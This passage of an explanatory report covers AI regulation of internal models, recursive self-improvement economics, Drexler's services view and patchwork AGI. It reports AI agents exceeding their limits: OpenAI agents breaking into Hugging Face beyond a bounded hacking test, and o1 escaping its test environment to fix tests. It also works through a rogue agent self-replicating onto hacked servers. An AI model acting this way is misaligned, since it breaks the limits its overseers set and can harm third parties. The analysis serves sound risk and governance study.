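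Internal models can also change quickly between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then modifies it every day in February. By March the system could be much more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is nearly identical to SB 53 on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with the state. Regulators can learn from the registrations which companies to watch, but not what models those companies have.

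*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment is still an open question. The act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal ones. But the main provision for general-purpose models refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would still be covered, because an explanatory passage treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

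The act also exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, along with testing and development before a system goes into service. A company might argue that an AI agent doing its research qualifies. Kwon and Casper disagree, because the purpose of that research is to build commercial products.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, is clearer about the risks. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and guard against insiders and against models that try to copy their own weights. But they only have to give regulators a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

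A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A model that a company never plans to release would have no release date from which to count those 30 days. The framework may contain other provisions, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about it.

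*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so its strongest check would come after a company had begun using a model internally. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would fit a case like the Hugging Face break-in, whether or not the model had been released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

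None of these proposals is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, as part of voluntary commitments. Auditors could look at internal use, but only as far as companies let them.

Access matters because a regulator cannot ask for records about a model it has never heard of. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies, where they could examine how staff monitor AI agents and what those agents have permission to do. This would have been relevant in July, when OpenAI had suitable monitoring software but wasn't using it on the tests that went wrong. Such access also carries risks, since details of a company's defenses could help a thief or a malicious employee. Delaney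 and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report confidentially to regulators about insider threats, and publish more of what they learn about misbehavior by AI systems.

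## Whether automated AI research could give one system a decisive lead

A company's most important use of an unreleased AI system may be research on its successor. A system that improves AI software gives the company a better system, which can then do more and better research. If this feedback loop were strong enough, one company's internal system could get far enough ahead of its rivals to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

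In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion does not follow automatically. Improvements may become harder to find, or research may run short of something AI cannot supply, such as chips.

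### A simple model of the loop

Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI researcher. The simplest model of the feedback loop assumes that the number of chips stays fixed and that AI does all the research, so each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research workforce.

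The easiest improvements tend to come first, which works against this. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles efficiency. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple to double efficiency.

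In general, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the workforce is now twice as large. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in time:

length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

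| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |

A small difference in r has a large effect because it compounds with each doubling. The tenth doubling takes more than 14 months if r is 0.7 and about 11 days if r is 1.2.

When r is above 1, the formula implies that software efficiency would eventually become infinite, after about nine months if r is 1.2. That is impossible, so the acceleration would have to stop sooner. We can therefore use r to judge whether progress would start to accelerate, but not how far it would go. Cunningham and colleagues note, for example, that if a program already uses chips at 50% of their potential, better programming can only double its speed.

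### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how quickly past research had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. In a follow-up paper for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2 for r, but treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. Values in that range could produce either a rapid explosion or a loop that quickly fades.

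Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slightly lower r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of about 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

This estimate depends heavily on the data. Assuming research effort triples each year, r is about 2.1 if algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year and about 0.8 if they become 2.5 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies for each of these rates, although the lower rate covers only the first stage of training. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this increase made total research effort grow much faster while algorithms improved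 at the same rate, r would be lower.

All of these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research and had more chips every year. They may not apply to AI systems doing research with a fixed number of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the loop is now, when AI does only part of the work. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their calculation, the loop can sustain itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point.

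On those figures, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half, whereas in the simple model it doubles effort. If r is 1 and the company adds no chips or staff, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they also think the loop is getting stronger.

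AI can therefore speed up a company's research without the speed-up being self-sustaining. A company whose researchers became twice as productive could still see progress slow if it stopped buying chips.

### Whether experiments would hold research back

The simple model includes only researchers, but AI research also requires experiments, which run on chips. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products and the other 90% for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the company's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

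If researchers and experiments contribute equally, doubling the researchers without adding experiments raises research output by only 41%. At an r of 1.2, each software doubling would then take 1.26 times as long as the one before, and the explosion would fade. Progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 2.

Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both this problem and a related one, that training a new model from scratch takes months. More efficient software also reduces the compute that each experiment and training run needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the number of experiments doubled along with the number of researchers, the original formula would apply again.

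That reply depends on small experiments remaining useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some improvements may therefore help only in very large training runs, and a company with a fixed number of chips could not keep making its runs larger. But companies may have found such improvements because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different improvements.

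Nobody has a good measure of how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt as inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labor and computing each team gets and compare the results, but this would be expensive.

### AI's judgment about experiments

AI could also reduce the need for chips by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability on eight AI research problems. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while one separate coding agent did the programming in every test. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

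The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the human standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If this carried over to real research, a company whose AI chose experiments twice as well could get by with half the computing time for experiments.

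The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Newer models mostly became faster at reaching good answers.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and found none with a component new to the scientific literature. They found none among the human submissions either, so the result may reflect the problems and the short time limit more than a weakness of AI.

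The test was also better defined than most research, because every problem came with a quick and reliable score and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant.

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated what would follow if the trend continued and applied to frontier research, though they call the results naive extrapolations. In one forecasting model, better research judgment alone was enough for an accelerating loop in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop became self-sustaining for most plausible parameter values, but only if AI directed every experiment and the company spent nothing on human researchers. No company is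 close to meeting the second condition.

### What AI companies have measured

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures from inside a company. In October 2026, its agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

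The averages in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) combine kinds of work with very different results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

These numbers measure how often agents finish the tasks people give them, not how fast research moves. If agents instantly did 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go less than twice as fast. The trend also depends on which tasks researchers choose. They may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some progress, or learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would exaggerate it.

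Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One recent model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

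A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly in the autumn, or if AI helped the company release models sooner without making each one much better. The October report is stronger evidence because it is based on measurements, though it is slightly older.

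The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic, where evaluators at METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

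The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

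Outsiders cannot check much of the case either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

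Together, the measurements make it likely that AI is speeding up research at some leading companies, perhaps nearly doubling its pace at Anthropic. They don't show that the feedback loop could sustain itself without more chips and people. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this is weaker than evidence that research will accelerate further.

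### Forecasts and the AI 2027 scenario

The best-known story about this feedback loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up work on the next and reaches superintelligence within a few years. The company keeps its best systems internal for much of that time. The scenario illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that events will follow that course.

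The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

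The forecasters have studied the subject closely, but their forecasts are not independent of the measurements. The November update relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, so counting both the estimate and the forecast as evidence would count some of the same information twice.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used METR's benchmark trend and internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare estimates of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete with 80% reliability. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario's projections were more than 100 times too high for both companies. The gap grew between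 June and October.

Internal data can understate AI's abilities, because some real tasks are badly specified or impossible. Anthropic's models may also be ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. Even so, automating research requires handling messy tasks, so a high score on tidy ones is a poor guide to how soon a company could do without human researchers. By contrast, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

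### One project or a whole economy

Faster AI research would not by itself concentrate power in one system. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and the economist Robin Hanson debated, mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias, whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought automated AI research could give one system a decisive lead. An AI able to improve its own design would become a better designer with each improvement, and it might go from unimpressive to overwhelming before others could respond. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny change can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows by itself. Self-improvement would start to grow in a similar way if each improvement led, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement instead of slightly less than one. Yudkowsky also argued that human brains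 are not vastly different from those of other apes, yet the difference was enough for humans to dominate the planet, so a modest improvement in the design of a mind might have enormous consequences.

Hanson agreed that growth could become much faster, with a future economy perhaps doubling in weeks or months, but expected that growth to be spread across many organizations. Farming and industry had each made growth far faster without letting one small group take over the world. In Hanson's view, most progress came from many small innovations, which spread through trade and copying. An AI project that tried to develop everything itself would lose the benefit of everyone else's work.

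The evidence since then supports parts of both positions. Frontier AI required enormous amounts of data and computing rather than one brilliant insight from a small team, and several companies reached similar results using similar methods, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But those companies built general systems through broadly similar training, without assembling a separate program for each skill. AI has also begun to contribute to its own development inside individual companies, as Yudkowsky predicted, though far more gradually than he expected.

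AI research could be automated without a single unified AI researcher, as Drexler argues. Even then, one company could own all the systems involved, so it might still get most of the benefits.

### How long a lead would last

A company with automated researchers might not get further ahead if its rivals had them too. But even if every company accelerated equally, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months behind, and the first software doubling takes one month, as in the earlier table. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, the size of its advantage depends heavily on r:

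| r | Leader's software efficiency, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.14 times |
| 1 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | About 70 times |

This is the best reason to worry that a small lead could become decisive. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power. If r is well below 1, however, faster research would shrink the gap, because the leader would reach the harder problems first while its rival was still making easier improvements.

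Even the 70-fold advantage would last only as long as the leader kept accelerating. If the leader reached a limit on software efficiency, a rival three months behind would reach the same limit three months later. A rival with more chips might get there sooner, since it could run more AI researchers and more experiments.

Discoveries also spread when employees change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, or thieves steal model weights or code. In *AI 2027*, China steals one of OpenBrain's most advanced models. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to remove information that could accelerate other developers. The company therefore believes that some of its advantage is knowledge others could use. That gives it a reason for secrecy, but it also means the advantage might not survive a leak.

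A lead in AI research might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as coding and mathematics. A company could gain a very large advantage in those areas while its systems remained only slightly better than its rivals' systems at running a business or persuading people. It would then have far more efficient algorithms but lack the broad abilities that a takeover requires. This limit might not last, because a system built to improve algorithms could discover a method that let AI learn other skills quickly.

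Even a short lead can be dangerous if its holder uses it in time. A 70-fold advantage for a few weeks might be enough for a devastating cyberattack. Seizing control of a country would probably take longer, because software efficiency does not speed up the building of factories or weapons by the same amount. Rivals and governments could use that time to respond if they knew about the lead.

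## The services reply: general ability spread over many bounded systems

A lead in AI is most dangerous when nobody else has anything comparable. Eric Drexler doubts that the first superintelligent agent would have such a lead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that general ability will probably arrive as a large collection of AI services, so other people would already have strong AI by the time anyone built a dangerous agent.

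### What a service is

A service, in Drexler's sense, delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One of his main examples is translation. A superhuman translation system would benefit from broad knowledge, including history, chemistry and a great deal of human psychology, but its only task would be to turn one text into another, and it would stop when that was done.

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would seek power relies on "convergent instrumental goals", subgoals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any open-ended aim. These subgoals don't help with a bounded task such as translating a chapter by noon. Drexler adds that developers optimize services for speed and economy, so a translation system that spent effort acquiring servers would lose out to one that only translated. He also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis,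 which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, to argue that a highly intelligent system can have a small goal.

Some services are agents. In a 2018 talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler gave the example of self-driving cars, which plan and make decisions but have a bounded task. He disputes the assumption that advanced AI must take the form of "The AI", a single system with broad goals that decides what to do with the world.

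### How a collection of services could be general

To match a general agent, a collection of services would need a way to handle tasks that no existing service covers, since a translation system, for example, can't design a rocket. Drexler answers that developing new services is itself a service. If a hospital wanted AI to schedule its operating rooms, one service could interpret the request and ask about anything unclear. Others could suggest designs, train and test the new system, and monitor it in use. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

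AI research divides up in the same way, into tasks such as improving training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything. By 2018, automated searches were finding better neural network designs than human experts could, though people still had to define what to search. Automating these tasks one by one could produce the feedback loop described in the previous section without any system rewriting itself. In the talk, Drexler described agents as products of this process rather than central to it.

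He expects people to keep making the important choices. Armies and companies may hand fast tactical decisions to AI, but strategic decisions are usually slow enough for a person to choose among options that AI has prepared.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) compares this to the history of machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers did better by building the car, the crane and the gun separately.

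### What this means for premise 3

Premise 3 is that one sufficiently capable system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If nobody needs a unified agent to get general ability, fewer people have a reason to build one, but the premise could still be true. Drexler's claim about timing matters more, because an agent that arrives in a world already full of strong AI needs far more capability to cause a catastrophe.

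Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from Bostrom's "superpowers", which substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Only one agent can have a particular superpower at a time, and none can have it if defenders have similar AI. A brilliant hacker might achieve little against networks that equally capable AI services had spent years securing.

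This argument is much stronger against the risk of takeover than against the risk of mass harm, which doesn't require overcoming everyone who resists. Drexler accepts that AI services could empower people who want to do harm, and he has since said that he expects misuse by people to be the dominant threat.

The services view is also compatible with premise 5. Drexler thinks AI research could remain spread across many groups, but acknowledges that rapid progress based on proprietary tools could concentrate strong capabilities in one leading group. A single company might then own the whole collection of services.

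### What Drexler concedes

Drexler accepted that dangerous agents were possible. In 2019 he wrote that comprehensive services would make AGI agents easier to build, and that people would probably build them unless someone actively prevented it. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warned that interacting services might begin to behave like an agent.

Drexler had imagined specialized systems for specialized jobs, but a single large language model turned out to be able to translate, write code and answer medical questions. After the release of GPT-4, he conceded that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had believed. He also wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents might arise fairly easily in the world his services model describes, and might be impossible to avoid. He still thought the services model fit reality quite well, partly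 because developers were adapting general models to focused roles.

As a reply to the concentration argument, the services view therefore mainly concerns what surrounds a dangerous system, rather than whether such a system could exist.

### A rogue agent among equals

Drexler proposes that people use AI services to prepare defenses before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. Some services would design attacks and others defenses. Simulations would test them against each other, deliberately favoring the attackers on technique but giving the defenders far more resources. People would then deploy the defenses that held up and watch for anyone gathering the physical means for an attack.

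An example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. A rogue agent has escaped from its developer and is copying itself onto hacked servers. After 30 days, it will have spread too widely for anyone to remove. The defenders have equally capable services and need 5 days to notice the agent, 10 to design a fix and 5 to install it. Each of the last three rows changes one condition.

| Situation | Agent needs | Defenders need | Defenders need, with ten times the computing |
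|---|---|---|---|
| Equal capability | 30 days | 20 days | 11 days |
| People take 20 extra days to approve the fix | 30 days | 40 days | 31 days |
| Defenders have weaker models, which take three times as long to design the fix | 30 days | 40 days | 13 days |
| Attack is easier, so the agent needs half the time | 15 days | 20 days | 11 days |

The defenders start with 10 days to spare, but any one of the three changes makes them lose. The last column assumes that with ten times the computing power, they design the fix ten times as fast. That saves them if their models are weaker or attack is easier, but not if people are slow to approve the fix. The assumption may be optimistic, because a weaker model might never find the fix, however many copies the defenders run.

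Slow reactions are a problem. OpenAI took about ten days to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Drexler would let AI handle urgent tactical responses. Letting AI disconnect one server is reasonable, but people may be less willing to let it shut down a country's networks without asking them first.

Defenders also need access to the best models, and safeguards can get in the way, as Hugging Face's staff found. If the rogue agent is a company's best internal model, everyone outside may have only weaker ones, and the company may be unable to trust other copies of the same model. Giving security teams early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, helps only if the model is safe to use.

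Whether attack is easier than defense depends on the domain. Drexler notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. Such a proof holds however clever the attacker is, but it covers only certain properties of the software, and an employee might still give away a password. Biology looks worse for defenders, since an attacker needs only one working pathogen, while defenders might need to vaccinate billions of people. Surveillance and physical controls could stop some attacks before they begin, but a worldwide surveillance system would also greatly help anyone planning to seize power. Drexler admits that his sketch raises more questions than it can explore.

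Another weakness of the plan is that it needs a period when strong services exist but rogue agents do not. Drexler gives reasons why services could come first, but not why they would come long before rogue agents. As soon as a service could write good long-term plans, someone might connect it to another that carried them out and give both access to the internet. Each service would have a bounded task, but those plans could still involve deceiving people or acquiring resources.

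The defenders' services might also help the rogue agent, as Karnofsky feared. Drexler thinks people could readily prevent this by using systems with different knowledge and roles, having some compete to expose flaws in the others' proposals, and not letting them remember earlier rounds. These precautions are sensible, but models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so using several companies' models may not provide enough diversity.

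### Why people might build unified agents anyway

Drexler thinks AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services can provide. But the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives several reasons to expect people to want agents. The essay responds to an earlier proposal, which Karnofsky helped popularize, for "tool AI" that gives advice but leaves all action to people.

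Gwern argues that users want results more than advice. They would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. Keeping a person involved also slows decisions down. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, making the algorithm infinitely fast would only double the overall speed. In tournaments where people and chess programs played as teams, the people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

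Agency may also make an AI system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which tools to use can learn more efficiently. An agent can also imitate a tool by only giving answers, so with enough training it should do at least as well as the tool.

These arguments count more against advice-only AI than against Drexler, who expects many services to be agents with bounded tasks. But the pressure to remove people would affect his services too. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) describes a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on how another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may end up with a combined system whose goal is to maximize shareholder value without limit. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant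 than other threat models.

The pressure would depend on how much is lost by waiting. If human checks delayed an AI-designed cancer treatment by a few weeks, most people would probably accept that for the sake of safety, but a trading firm might not accept a delay of one second.

Ngo mainly objects that powerful services are hard to make safe, and that weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Some work is hard to divide among services. To write the comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it along the way, and it is unclear how separate services for understanding and writing would share that impression.

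Ngo points out that an "overseer" service that coordinated the others would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to manage long projects. If it also had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Developers following Drexler's approach could divide the overseer into smaller services too, but a rival with an undivided overseer might then outperform them.

Ngo also notes that systems trained as a whole often beat systems that people assemble from parts they understand. In a 2018 talk, Drexler questioned whether this could work for general ability, asking what single reward would train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis. Text prediction has since provided much of the answer, because it teaches a model both chemistry and Greek, though not tennis. Assembled systems may still handle the hardest tasks first, until developers have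 enough data and computing power to train one model for the whole job.

Alexander reaches no firm conclusion in his review, but he expects pressure to build unified agents eventually. He says agents might be easier to train than services, for instance if developers train AI in simulated worlds and agent-like drives appear unnoticed. But he also thinks that if AI of the current kind reached superintelligence first, it would give people a way to deal with hostile agents later.

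### How well today's systems fit

AI companies in late 2026 mostly sell what Drexler would call services, such as coding help and translation. People still assign much of the work, including the research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete. But one general model, given different instructions and tools, often does jobs that Drexler expected separate systems to do. The Claude agents that found an unfamiliar enzyme system had general abilities, but scientists directed them in a bounded search.

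The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into the services view. The agents were given a bounded task, a hacking test, but did not stay within it. Drexler could reply that OpenAI had failed to limit the resources the agents used or to penalize harm outside the test. Those are good precautions for building services, but the need for them weakens his case that developers would produce well-bounded systems simply by optimizing them for a task.

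*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. For example, OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. It also points out that companies deliberately make their AI agentic because customers want it. These are good reasons to expect more agents, but neither o1 nor the Hugging Face attackers clearly had a goal beyond succeeding at their immediate task. They exceeded their limits to achieve small goals, which fits neither Drexler's well-behaved services nor an agent trying to control the world.

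It would be stronger evidence against Drexler if companies found that they had to give AI broad, open-ended goals in order to compete.

### General ability with no single seat

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) takes Drexler's idea in a more worrying direction. It argues that general ability could first appear in a group of agents, none of which is general enough to count as AGI, and calls this "patchwork AGI".

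In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C to extract the figures and agent D to analyze trends, then combines the results into a summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. A much larger network, with agents that could discover and hire one another, might be able to do nearly everything people can.

Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to favor networks of many bounded systems, because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to one another would make such networks easier to form. General ability could build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduced a better coordinating agent. People might not notice, since there would be no new model to test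 and no clear moment when the ability arrived.

Safety tests on individual agents could miss the danger too. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a system for governing economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its own monitoring has this gap. Every agent might pass its audit while the group has general abilities that no audit measured. Responsibility would also be hard to trace if many agents with different owners each contributed a small part of the harm.

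Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track what groups of agents can do together. One warning sign would be a group that regularly solved many kinds of problems none of its members could solve alone. Another would be a stable cluster of agents exchanging unusually large amounts of information.

If patchwork AGI came first, the concentration argument would be wrong about where the danger lies. It would lie in the network, some of whose members could be narrow or well behind the frontier. But the network might be less spread out than it seems. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents could be copies of one base model, in which case they might count as a single system in the broad sense that premise 3 allows. A network that relied on one coordinating agent would also have an obvious place to monitor or shut down. A network would be hardest to oversee if different companies'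 agents traded skills without a coordinator.

The patchwork hypothesis has also become somewhat less likely to describe how general ability first appears. In late 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models failed at software tasks that take people three hours or more. Single models can now do much longer tasks, so they depend less on other agents' skills. Companies would still have a financial reason to combine cheaper models.

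Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe and regulate interactions between agents more easily than what happens inside one model. They propose markets in which every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, tamper-proof records show who did what, and automatic "circuit breakers" slow or halt trading when activity looks dangerous. The agents would work in a sandbox, an environment with controlled connections to the outside world.

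These controls have drawbacks. Every connection that lets an agent affect the real world could also spread harm, but removing those connections would make the agent less valuable. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so agents with fewer checks could win customers unless the market rewarded safety. Human approval might also fail if agents produced more requests than people could review.

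A companion paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), distinguishes agent economies that people design from those that arise unplanned as AI spreads. It describes an open, unplanned economy as the default, which would mean agents taking part in the existing human economy. A network would then be easier to govern than a single AGI only if companies and governments built controls before businesses came to depend on agents that operated without them.

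## The diffusion reply: harm comes through use, and use spreads slowly

How long companies and governments have to build such controls depends on how quickly people start using AI for things that matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect that adoption to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the diffusion view that AI does good and harm mainly when people deploy it, and that institutions slow deployment.

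Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, as they do electricity and the internet, and they expect it to have profound effects. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

They also say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. This limits the essay's force against the concentration argument, which is about extreme outcomes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5%, the median outcome would still include no catastrophe.

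### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. The table extends an example about lawyers from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods that make AI more capable | A better language model | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
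| Innovation | Companies build products with those methods | A legal research tool that runs on the model | Testing takes time where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | A person or organization decides to use the product | One law firm buys the tool | Users have to learn new habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Most law firms reorganize their work around such tools | Organizations, professions and laws have to change |

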